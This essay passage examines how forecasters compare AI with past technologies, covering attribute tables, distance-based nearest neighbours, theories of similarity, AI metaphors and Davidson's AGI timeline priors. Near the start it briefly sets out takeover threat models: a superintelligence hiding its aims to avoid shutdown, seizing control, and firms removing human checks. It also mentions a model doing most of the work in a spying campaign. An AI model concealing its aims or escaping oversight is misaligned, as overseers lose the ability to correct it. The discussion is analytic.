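Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so its scores come from definitions, extrapolation and argument. It scores high on breadth because the definition covers nearly all cognitive work. Its cost score is extrapolated from language models and would be wrong if someone found a much cheaper method.

The other four scores depend on arguments that people dispute:

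- **Harm.** A system that plans better than people and has different goals might take control, and they might be unable to stop it. This assumes that the system would have such goals and some way to act on them in the physical world.
- **Speed.** People could copy the software onto computers that already exist. But each copy might need so much hardware that only a few could run.
- **Freedom to act.** Companies in competition would gain by removing slow human checks. They could also decide to keep the checks, or a law could require them.
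- **Visibility.** A system that expected people to shut it down would have a reason to hide its aims. Weaker systems might try something similar first and do it badly, which would give people a warning.

These arguments may be good, but the scores based on them rest on a different sort of evidence from the rest of the table. Someone can check the cost of a guidance system by asking the manufacturer, but no one can check in that way whether a superintelligence would hide its aims. Experiments on existing models might make one answer more plausible.

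The scores are also less independent than they look. Language models and superintelligence differ on only one attribute, visibility, and by only one step, perhaps partly because people now imagine superintelligence as a more capable language model. If so, an average that includes both counts some of the same evidence twice.

### What a single row for AI hides

A forecaster who treats the four kinds of AI as one technology has to combine their four scores on each attribute into one. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the mean, the maximum and the most common value give three different profiles. The second column leaves out superintelligence.

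| Attribute | Mean of all four | Mean of the existing three | Maximum | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | 2.75 | 2.67 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth of use | 2.25 | 2.00 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost at the frontier | 2.75 | 2.67 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed of spread | 2.75 | 2.67 | 3 | 3 |
| Freedom to act | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 |
| Visibility of failures | 1.75 | 2.00 | 3 | 1 |

The three existing kinds of AI average exactly 2 on both breadth and visibility, the same as if each had scored medium. The average therefore makes AI look middling on the two attributes where its kinds differ most.

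The mean also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, which is hard to defend for harm. "High" covers both the loss of an airliner and the death of everyone on Earth. If a coder scored harm by powers of ten instead, the loss of the 1988 airliner would score about 2.5 and human extinction about 9.9, and superintelligence would dominate the average.

The maximum describes a technology that scores high on every attribute, and none of the four kinds does. It is also misleading as a worst case, because high visibility is reassuring. The single row describes a technology with the breadth of language models and failures as visible as those of weapons. A cautious forecaster would use the minimum for visibility and the maximum for everything else, which would give the same profile as superintelligence.

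The most common value for each attribute is also superintelligence's value, so a forecaster who used these values to describe typical AI would be describing the only one of the four kinds that does not exist. This happens because the three existing kinds have no most common value for breadth or visibility, and adding superintelligence breaks both ties.

A small change in opinion can therefore change the overall result for a row. Suppose a coder thinks that a superintelligence would fail spectacularly and scores its visibility high. The most common value for AI then changes from low to high, although nobody has learned anything new about an existing system. The mean rises less, from 1.75 to 2.25.

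Each of the three summaries has some use. A forecaster can use the maximum, one attribute at a time, to judge whether any AI could do a certain kind of damage. The mean is better for estimating total effects, but only if each kind of AI is weighted by how much people use it, which for now would give superintelligence a weight of zero. None of them shows which scores occur together, and a comparison with past technologies depends on that.

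### How existing schemes choose their unit

Organisations that classify AI for practical purposes have mostly avoided treating it as a single technology. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a framework whose unit of analysis is one AI system used in one setting. Its criteria include who the system affects, whether they can opt out, how widely it is used and how autonomously it acts.

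The OECD's scale for freedom to act has four levels. At the lowest, a person can use or ignore the system's output. At the second, the system acts only if a person agrees. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement. The first table above merges the lowest two levels.

Two of the framework's examples show why each system's scores should be kept together. A program that helps a bank decide on loans scores low on autonomy, but it could affect people's rights, and a breakdown would disrupt an essential service. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, scores high on autonomy and affects neither rights nor essential services. A forecaster who combined the two by taking the higher score on each attribute would be describing a highly autonomous system that could affect people's rights, which neither program is.

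A survey also tested whether people would agree on the framework's scores. It drew more than 850 responses, of which 151 were complete classifications of one of seven systems. Respondents agreed more about specific applications than about general ones. For AlphaGo Zero, agreement was high on 11 of the 24 criteria with results, compared with only 4 for an online shop's recommendation engine.

The engine's autonomy was one of the points of disagreement, and no answer got more than half the responses, possibly because the scale allows opposite answers. The engine chooses what to display without anyone's approval, which suggests the highest level, but the shopper can ignore its suggestions, which suggests the lowest. The table above uses the first reading, so recommenders score high. On the second reading they would score low, and the four kinds would no longer have the same score on any attribute.

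The OECD found its framework better suited to specific applications than to general systems, so it classified the language model GPT-3 only as a tool for creative writing. It noted that the same model would need a different classification if someone used it for medical advice. The OECD also recorded GPT-3 as a prototype in narrow use. People now use language models far more widely, so a table row for them needs to include the date of the classification.

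Vermeer uses a much larger unit in his comparison for RAND. He describes each technology as a group of related devices, systems and technical knowledge, and scores the whole group. Even so, some of his scores depend on the date. He lists the barriers to competing in the development of the internet as "decreasing over time". His scores for genetic engineering describe the period around the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules for the field.

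Vermeer's table has no column for AI. He describes three scenarios, which differ in how risky AI turns out to be, how hard it is to build and whether governments can control its physical parts. Two of them lead to the nuclear and internet comparisons discussed earlier. In the third, AI is dangerous but easy to build, and Vermeer thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be the best guide. The scenarios are a conditional form of splitting, in which the choice of comparison depends on how AI scores and doesn't require settling what AI as a whole is like.

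Psychologists have a third approach, called the psychometric paradigm. They ask many people to rate risks on the same scales, such as how deadly a risk is or how much dread it causes. Researchers can then compare any two risks by their average ratings.

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) has the largest set of this kind, with ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine scales, including whether a risk is new or old, whether people face it voluntarily and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The nine ratings explained about 82% of the differences in how risky people thought the sources were. The unit of analysis is whatever a word or short phrase calls to mind, and "artificial intelligence" is one entry alongside nuclear energy and vaccination. This makes AI easy to compare with older technologies, but its average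 scores can combine ratings from people thinking of chatbots and people thinking of killer robots.

Other surveys distinguish many uses of AI but leave out the older technologies. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025) surveyed 587 people in the United States about 100 applications. Average judgements ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability explained over 90% of the variation. A single acceptability score for AI would discard nearly all of this information.

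A German survey used an even more specific unit, the short scenario. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports that 1,100 people each rated 15 scenarios from a set of 71 that included autonomous warfare and AI-generated art. Each scenario therefore received about 230 ratings, enough for a reasonably stable average.

Some researchers have chosen units broader than a single scenario but narrower than AI as a whole. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) measures how threatening people find a particular function, such as recommendation or decision-making, in a particular field, such as medicine. The surveys behind *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* covered autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence, which the researchers picked because they differ in maturity, public familiarity and whether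 they are civilian or military. Of the four kinds of AI, only autonomous weapons has its own row there.

It would be hard to combine the surveys of AI applications with the ratings of older technologies, because the respondents and questions were different. It should be possible to ask about both in one survey. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the psychometric approach to AI and notes that researchers have already used it for nuclear energy and gene technology.

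Even a combined survey would measure people's beliefs about a technology, and beliefs about separate attributes tend to influence one another. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that earlier research consistently found that people tend to see useful technologies as safer. A forecaster who took the cost and harm of a language model from such ratings might be measuring how much people like chatbots. Public ratings are good evidence for forecasts of acceptance or regulation, but a poor substitute for accident records and budgets in forecasts of physical harm.

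## How the choice of unit changes the nearest neighbours

Which past technologies have the scores closest to AI's depends on whether AI has one row or four. The example below uses invented numbers because the real evidence on attributes is too patchy for clean arithmetic. Each technology has a score from 0 to 10 for each of three attributes: lethality (how many people it could kill), breadth (how many uses it has) and cost (how expensive a leading version is to build).

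| Technology | Lethality | Breadth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Autonomous weapons | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Language models | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Superintelligence | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| *Average AI* | 5 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| Broadcast television | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Guided missiles | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Electricity | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Civil aviation | 4 | 5 | 7 |

"Average AI" is the single row for AI, made from the mean of the four kinds.

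The next table gives the straight-line (Euclidean) distances, with every attribute weighted equally. For example, the distance between language models and civil aviation is √(1² + 4² + 1²), or 4.24.

| | Television | Missiles | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Aviation | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 1.00 | 6.63 | 8.31 | 10.34 | 4.69 | Television |
| Autonomous weapons | 5.39 | 1.41 | 9.95 | 5.74 | 4.90 | Missiles |
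| Language models | 7.00 | 9.17 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 4.24 | Electricity |
| Superintelligence | 12.08 | 9.95 | 7.07 | 8.00 | 8.06 | Electricity |
| *Average AI* | 5.08 | 5.18 | 4.93 | 6.73 | 1.35 | Aviation |

Each of the three existing kinds of AI has one very close neighbour, different for each kind, while superintelligence has none. The average AI is very close to civil aviation, which is not the nearest neighbour of any of the four kinds.

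### Why the average lands on aviation

Differences in opposite directions cancel when a forecaster averages scores. Autonomous weapons score 4 points below aviation on breadth and language models score 4 points above it, so their mean equals aviation's score even though neither resembles aviation in breadth.

The size of the effect follows from a rule about averages. For any past technology T,

average of d(T, each kind)² = d(T, average AI)² + V

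where V is the average squared distance of the four kinds from their own mean. Here V is 30.4, whichever past technology T stands for. For aviation, the average squared distance to the four kinds is 32.3, made up of 1.8 for the distance to the average AI and 30.4 for the spread among the kinds (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). A forecaster who works from the single row sees the 1.8 and never sees the 30.4. In fact the average AI is closer to aviation than to any kind of AI, since even language models are 4.10 away from it.

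The same rule partly justifies the result. V is the same for every past technology, so the one nearest the average is also the best compromise, with the smallest average squared distance to the four kinds. Aviation is the second-nearest neighbour of all three existing kinds. Someone who had to pick a single precedent for everything called AI could reasonably pick aviation, though it fits each kind badly.

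Leaving out superintelligence doesn't help. The mean of the three existing kinds is still closest to aviation, at 1.63.

Averaging only two kinds can cause the same problem. Language models and recommenders share a working principle, and their mean is (2, 6, 6). Its nearest neighbour is again aviation, at a distance of 2.45, although one of the two kinds is almost identical to electricity and the other to television. The mean of language models and superintelligence is nearest to electricity, at 3.57, so superintelligence appears to have a precedent half as far away as its own nearest neighbour.

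### The weight of an average and the average of the weights

This problem remains when a forecaster uses every past technology, weighted by similarity, because the result still depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the weighting. The table uses the weight 1/(1 + d).

| Past technology | Weight for the average AI | Average of the weights for the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 0.16 | 0.21 |
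| Missiles | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Electricity | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Aviation | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Aviation has by far the largest weight in one column and the second smallest in the other. After the weights are divided by their total, aviation supplies 41% of the forecast for the average AI. If the forecaster instead makes four separate forecasts and averages them, aviation supplies only 19%. An outcome that had occurred only in aviation would have a probability of 0.41 by the first method and 0.19 by the second.

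When the four kinds are combined into one row, their differences from aviation partly cancel. The distance to aviation falls from an average of 5.47 to 1.35, which raises aviation's weight. The weighting formula also gives disproportionate weight to very close matches. Television is 1.00 from recommenders and far from the other three kinds, and that one close match, which is lost in the combined row, is enough to give it a high average weight.

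The gap is wider if the weight falls faster with distance. With e⁻ᵈ as the weight, aviation supplies 93% of the forecast when the four kinds of AI are averaged first, but 7% when each kind is forecast separately and the forecasts are then averaged. Forecasters who prefer this formula because it gives more weight to close precedents should be especially wary of combining the kinds first.

### When nothing is close

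Superintelligence is at a distance of 7.07 from electricity, about five times the distance between autonomous weapons and missiles. A nearest-neighbour rule still returns electricity because it selects the closest technology, however far away it is.

Similarity weights do not fix this, because the formula divides by the total weight. With e⁻ᵈ, two past technologies at distances 1 and 2 receive 73% and 27% of the weight, and so do two at distances 7 and 8. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the shares unchanged, so the forecast doesn't reflect how remote the precedents are. With 1/(1 + d), the weights become more equal as distances grow. For superintelligence, the five shares run from 15% to 24%, so the estimate is close to the unweighted base rate for five technologies that don't resemble it.

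Machine learning has the same difficulty. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that models normally make a prediction even when it is likely to be wrong, and survey methods for withholding it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) names two reasons to withhold a prediction: ambiguity, where the right label is unclear, and novelty, where the new case falls in a region with little or no past data. For methods based on nearest neighbours, the smallest distance is a simple measure of novelty, and *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes using it to score how much of an outlier a case is.

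A forecaster has two reasons not to rely on superintelligence's nearest neighbour. Even the nearest technology is far away, and electricity, nuclear weapons and aviation are within one point of each other, so a small change in scoring could make any of them the nearest.

A distance cut-off turns this into a rule. The forecaster ignores any past technology further away than a set distance, and makes no forecast by comparison if none is left. With a cut-off of 3, television remains a comparison for recommenders, missiles for autonomous weapons and electricity for language models. No past technology is close enough to superintelligence, so the forecaster has to estimate its effects in some other way or admit to not knowing.

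Climate scientists already work like this when they ask whether a future climate has any present-day equivalent. *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean* measures the novelty of a place's climate by its distance from the most similar climate in a baseline set. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* describes places by the mix of species that the climate could support, and counts two as equivalent only if they are less than 10% dissimilar. It uses 10% as a balance, because that cut-off did not make every pair of places count as different but was still sensitive enough to pick out equivalents.

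The cut-off is partly a matter of judgement. Biologists who classified organisms by computed similarity had the same problem. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), a post on the philosophy of biology, bacteriologists tended to group organisms at 70% similarity, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or 99%.

In the example, any cut-off from 1.5 to 4.2 gives the same neighbours, so the choice matters less than one might fear. At 5, aviation becomes a neighbour of all three existing kinds of AI, and at 7.5 electricity becomes a neighbour of superintelligence. Below 1, no kind of AI has a precedent. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (Windows on Theory, 2023) takes roughly this last position. It describes modern AI as a fundamentally new concept and expresses distrust of articles which claim that AI is nothing new because it is just like some earlier thing.

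A less arbitrary cut-off would compare distances with ordinary variation. *Climate analogs can catalyze cross-regional dialogs for US specialty crop adaptation* scales each climate variable by how much it varies locally from year to year, so a difference counts as large only relative to that variation. For technologies, disagreement between coders could serve the same purpose. If two people scoring the same technology typically end up 2 points apart, a distance of 1.4 between technologies is no evidence of a difference, while a distance of 7 is hard to attribute to disagreement.

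The nearest match also depends on which past technologies are on the list. The ocean study compared results for a worldwide baseline with those for a single hemisphere, and a shorter list can only push the nearest match further away. This list has only five technologies, so a longer one might contain a better match for superintelligence. That technology would have to be about as deadly as nuclear weapons and about as widely useful as electricity, and there is no obvious candidate.

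Combining past technologies has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster merges missiles and nuclear weapons into one row for "advanced weapons" and gives it their mean scores (8.5, 1.5, 7.5). Autonomous weapons are then 3.57 from their nearest neighbour instead of 1.41. With a cut-off of 3, they no longer have a precedent, although nothing about them or about missiles has changed.

Applying a cut-off to the distance between nearest neighbours does not reveal the problem with the average AI. Aviation is 1.35 from the average AI, so it passes easily, and it is a slightly closer match than missiles are for autonomous weapons. The cut-off should also apply within each combined row, so that kinds further from the row's mean than the cut-off allows do not share a row. All four kinds of AI fail that test at any cut-off below 4.10.

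### Dropping or stretching an attribute

The nearest neighbours can also depend on which attributes are in the table. A quick check is to remove each attribute in turn. The three existing kinds and the average AI each keep the same nearest neighbour whichever attribute the forecaster removes.

Superintelligence, by contrast, is 1.00 from electricity when lethality is left out, which is as close as any match in the full table. When breadth is left out instead, its distance from nuclear weapons is zero. Two forecasters who each left out a different one of these attributes could therefore both claim an excellent precedent for opposite forecasts.

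Changing a scale can also change the nearest neighbour, but less visibly. If lethality ran from 0 to 12 instead of 0 to 10, with every score stretched to match, superintelligence would be 8.46 from electricity and still 8.00 from nuclear weapons, so its nearest neighbour would switch from electricity to nuclear weapons. Any stretch of more than about 13% is enough, and a difference of that size in how a questionnaire labels its top score would be easy to miss.

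Researchers often standardise scores by dividing each attribute by its spread, so that the units of measurement don't matter. In the example, the past technologies differ much less on cost than on the other two attributes, so standardising makes a one-point difference in cost count more than twice as much as before. All five nearest neighbours stay the same. But standardising is still a choice of weights, and the spread depends on which past technologies are in the table. The crop researchers' method also corrects for attributes that rise and fall together, which would otherwise count the same thing twice. It then adjusts for the number of attributes. Distances tend to grow as a forecaster adds attributes, so without this adjustment a cut-off of 3 would usually be stricter in a table with thirty attributes than in one with three.

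The crop researchers ran their search twice, once with temperature and rainfall alone and once with measures that matter to farmers, such as the length of the frost-free season. Repeating the search with different attributes is probably the best approach for comparisons with AI too. A forecast of deaths and a forecast of how fast firms will adopt a technology need different attributes, and there is no reason to expect both searches to find the same neighbours.

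### Goodman and Tversky on similarity

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the difficulty was more basic than the choice of scale. In an essay from the early 1970s, available in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), he argues that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respect. Which bags at an airport are most alike, for example, depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination.

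In Goodman's view, counting shared properties does not measure how similar two things are. If any group of things counts as a property that its members share, then any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. Counting only the important properties does not solve this problem, because importance depends on the context and on people's interests.

Goodman's most important objection for forecasters is that similarity can't tell them which prediction to make. He grants that the future will resemble the past, because it is bound to do so in some way. But many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and each puts the next point in a different place. Every one of those places resembles the earlier points in some respect. He suspects that people learn which similarities matter from successful predictions.

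This objection is serious when a forecast is based on a table of attributes that someone chose because they seemed natural. It is weaker when those attributes have predicted the outcome in question before, though this is hard to establish with so few past technologies. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) makes a related defence from psychology. It accepts that "is similar to" has almost no meaning until the context supplies the respects in which things are compared, but argues that people supply them in systematic ways. In one experiment it cites, people judged a snake and a raccoon much less similar when given no context than when asked to think of them as pets.

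In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky tested how context changes judgements of similarity. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Two of the options were always Sweden and Hungary, and the third varied.

| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway in the list of options reversed whether Sweden or Hungary was judged more similar to Austria. Tversky argued that people sort the options into groups and then give more weight to the features that members of a group share. With Norway on the list, Sweden and Norway form a pair, which leaves Austria grouped with Hungary. Across 20 such sets, choices shifted by an average of 9 percentage points.

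The unit of analysis is a simpler explanation for much of the reversal, since most of the swing comes from how many rows each region has. Norway takes votes from Sweden because the two are so alike, and Poland had been taking votes from Hungary. If each pair counts as one option, the Scandinavian share falls only from 49% to 40%, and the combined share for Hungary and Poland rises from 51% to 60%.

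Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments and found an average shift of 4.75%, about half the original figure. When they removed the effect of similar options splitting the vote, only 0.41% remained, which was not statistically significant. FORRT's replication database entry, *Features of similarity*, records the outcome as mixed. Forecasters should probably worry less about hidden changes in how people perceive similarity and more about near-duplicates in the list of options. If experts choose AI's closest precedent from a list of five weapons and one communications technology, those who think AI is like a weapon will split their votes among the five.

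Other parts of Tversky's work do not depend on that experiment. He argued that distance is a poor model of how people judge likeness, partly because distance is the same in both directions. People judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. His alternative compares features:

similarity of a to b = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A only) − β·f(B only)

A and B are the features of the two things, f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are the weights given to the shared and unshared features. If α and β differ, the direction of the comparison matters. Straight-line distance measures only differences, so it has no equivalent of the first term, which counts shared features.

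Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. Most people in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, 67% as the more similar pair and 70% as the more different. The first term explains this result, because people knew more about the Germanys and could think of more features the two shared and more that set them apart. The same may be true of the nuclear analogy for AI. People know a great deal about nuclear weapons, so the analogy's defenders can list many similarities and its critics many differences, and both lists can be accurate.

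Tversky also used an example based on William James to show that two things can each be like a third without being like each other. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica is not like Russia. Similarly, language models are like recommenders in how they learn and like superintelligence in their breadth, but that is no reason to put recommenders and superintelligence in the same row.

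### Which kind of AI each published analogy fits

Most published comparisons involve no arithmetic, but they depend on the same choices. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. Sorting them by the kind of AI they fit best groups them differently.

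| Kind of AI | Analogies that fit it best |
|---|---|
| Recommender systems | An advisor or coach |
| Autonomous weapons | A killer robot; an animal used in war |
| Language models | A "stochastic parrot" that repeats patterns without understanding; a blurry copy of the web; a base for other technologies |
| Superintelligence | A god; an alien; humanity's successor |
| Several kinds at once | The new electricity; a black box; a fourth industrial revolution |

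Some of these could be classified differently. An AI therapist, for example, is also an advisor, and today it is likely to be a language model. But few analogies suit all four kinds, and those that do tend to be vague. "Black box", for instance, describes how most users see almost any complicated machine.

The catalogue lists nuclear weapons as an example of AI as a critical strategic asset, a framing that draws attention to proliferation and races between states. In the worked example, nuclear weapons are not the nearest neighbour of anything. They match superintelligence exactly on lethality and cost but differ from it by 8 points on breadth. Electricity is an excellent match for language models. When one person says that AI is the new electricity and another says that it is the new atom bomb, they may agree about electricity and nuclear weapons but have different kinds of AI in mind.

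Choosing one kind of AI does not settle which analogy to use. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, human combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and Maas notes that these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. Since the lawyers are all discussing the same kind of AI, their disagreement is about which respects of similarity matter, as Goodman would expect.

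Maas does not think an analogy can be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his view as saying that suitability depends on which aspects of the technology one cares about or wants to regulate. That is reasonable for a metaphor that frames a debate, but a precedent used for forecasting has to meet a higher standard, because the forecast can turn out false. It also needs a recorded outcome, which rules out most of the 55 analogies, including gods and aliens. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, nuclear weapons, markets and bureaucracies are among the few with a history to consult.

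In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, and some also compress it into a simpler form. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, so none of them needs to know all of it. In their account, a language model similarly summarises an enormous body of human writing and lets people rearrange it.

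Farrell and colleagues define the unit of their analogy unusually carefully. It covers models of language, images, audio and video, but not robots that try to learn about the world for themselves or hypothetical future systems that would act as intelligent agents. The analogy could extend to recommenders, because they sort what other people have made, as does internet search, which is on their list of earlier technologies, but it isn't useful for understanding autonomous weapons.

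They also reject the match with electricity, whose effects they consider markedly different from those of cultural and social technologies. To see what the disagreement is about, suppose a forecaster adds a fourth attribute to the worked example, how far a technology organises information that people have produced, and scores language models 10, television 8 and everything else in the past 1. Language models are then 9.06 from electricity and 7.28 from television, so television is the nearest neighbour, though neither is close. To find out whether print or markets are any closer, the forecaster would need to add them to the table. The forecaster would then have changed both the attributes and the list of cases because of one argument about what matters.

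Comparing language models with print suggests different practical lessons from comparing them with electricity. Farrell and colleagues point out that print helped spread the ideas behind the French Revolution, and that editors, peer review and libel law developed to temper print's effects. Someone who takes electricity as the precedent would look at productivity and wiring standards instead. Both sets of lessons could apply, since the two analogies concern different aspects of language models.

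The weakest part of the argument is the claim that large models are fundamentally different from agents. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up from 2026, still calls it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. But people now give language models long tasks, and in the spying campaign that Anthropic reported, the model did most of the work. A system without motives of its own can still take actions that no printing press or market could. Print and markets look like better precedents than electricity for questions about culture, misinformation or who profits from writing, but they share too few relevant attributes with a language model to be much help in predicting what it might do when using a computer unsupervised.

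## How the choice of unit changes timeline estimates

A forecast of when a technology will arrive needs a start date, an end point and a rate of progress. For AI, all three depend on what the forecaster counts as AI. Research on AI in general goes back to the 1950s, while language models of today's kind are less than ten years old. "Human-level AI" can mean one machine that does everything or a different machine for each job. AI improves much faster at some tasks, such as writing software, than at others, such as driving.

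### Start dates

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) gives a rule that makes it easy to calculate how the start date affects a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He deliberately leaves out how AI works and how close it seems to the goal, and relies mainly on how long people have tried without success and how long comparable projects have taken.

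The rule has four inputs:

- The start date is when serious attempts began. Failures before that date do not count.
- The trial is the unit of effort, such as one calendar year of research.
- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds, as someone would judge it before any failures.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the estimate falls after failures. A higher number represents more confidence in f, so the estimate falls more slowly.

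Davidson usually assumes one virtual success. A forecaster who sets f at 1/300 therefore starts as if they had already seen one success in 300 trials. Each year without AGI adds a failure, so after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n), or 1/(1/f + n) for any f.

To find the chance over a longer period, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failure in each year. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within the next m years is

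P = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 wants to estimate the chance of AGI within ten years, so m is 10. Someone who treats AI as one technology would probably start counting in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth project, and find 70 failed years. Someone who thinks only deep learning could lead to AGI might start in 2012, when AlexNet won its image-recognition contest, and find 14.

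| First-trial probability | 1956 start | 2012 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With f at 1/2, the later start more than triples the estimate. With f at 1/300, it adds only half a percentage point.

The difference comes from the term 1/f − 1, which is the number of virtual failures. It is 1 when f is 1/2 and 299 when f is 1/300. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 removes 56 real failures, which reduces the denominator from 81 to 25 in the first case but only from 379 to 323 in the second. Someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so the choice of start date has little effect on their estimate.

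Davidson illustrates this with a visitor to an unfamiliar country who has had ten dry days. If the visitor's initial estimate of the chance of rain on any day was 1/2, it drops to 1/12. If it was 1/50, it drops only to 1/60.

The value of 1/2 comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the probability of an event when all you know is how often it has happened. Applied to AGI, the rule implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson rejects this because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The large effect of the start date therefore depends on a starting belief that few people would defend.

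### Units in the first-trial probability

A more sensible starting belief makes the start date matter less and f matter more. Davidson favours values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. With f = 1/300, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for 2020 to 2036, the period he cared about, which matches his table.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful illustrated guide to the report, wrongly gives the report's best guess for f as 4%. That figure is the report's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. Using 4% as f in the formula would give a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

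Davidson arrives at his range from four reference classes:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field has explicitly tried to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he suggests 1/300 as a conservative value for f.
- Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. He supposes that there were ten and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed in a decade, which puts f below 1/100.
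- Developments that transformed work and society. He assumes that there have been two, which puts f below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 a year, though he doubts that this is much like building AGI.

Each of these classes has its own unit, which a forecaster could define differently. Counting steam power, electricity and computing as separate transformations would give more than two past cases and raise the ceiling on f. Dividing the ten current projects into twenty would lower the ceiling for each, unless the forecaster also expected more of them to succeed. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three. Tripling f raises the ten-year estimate from 2.6% to 5.6%, and dividing f by three lowers the estimate to 1.0%.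 Either change affects the estimate much more than moving the start date to 2012 does.

Splitting AI into several approaches can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three kinds of deep learning could each lead to AGI and gives each its own row, with a 2012 start and f at 1/300. Each has a 3.1% chance of succeeding within ten years. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.0%, nearly three times the estimate for a single row. Setting f to 1/900 for each row lowers the combined chance to 3.2%.

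By contrast, the broadest unit can make the estimate very low. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so someone could argue for a start date of 5000 BC. The formula then gives about a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036 for any f in Davidson's range. Davidson thinks this is misleading because technology advanced so slowly in the ancient world. When he weights each year by measures such as economic growth, the thousands of years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate rises to around 3% with f at 1/300.

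Davidson's own late start date is 2000, roughly when people could first afford as much computing power as he thinks a human brain has. With f at 1/100, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. His final forecast gives 85% of the weight to the 1956 start and 15% to the 2000 start, and also allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

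The definition of a trial has a larger effect. If each trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If each trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system, the estimate is 15%. Both quantities have grown quickly, so the same 16 years contain more trials. A forecaster who split AI into kinds would need separate growth figures for each, and the figures for recommender systems and weapons would probably differ considerably from those for language models.

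Davidson also tries splitting AGI into several goals that researchers must reach, each with its own first-trial probability. This lowers the chance of success in the first few decades but makes little difference by 2036, because he makes no assumption about how many of the goals researchers have already reached. He lists as a related weakness of the main version that a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would probably not change his inputs. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that the definition can matter a great deal.

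### End points

Three of the four kinds of AI already exist, so a forecast of when "AI" will arrive must refer to something more capable. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on AI, uses two end points. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when someone could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

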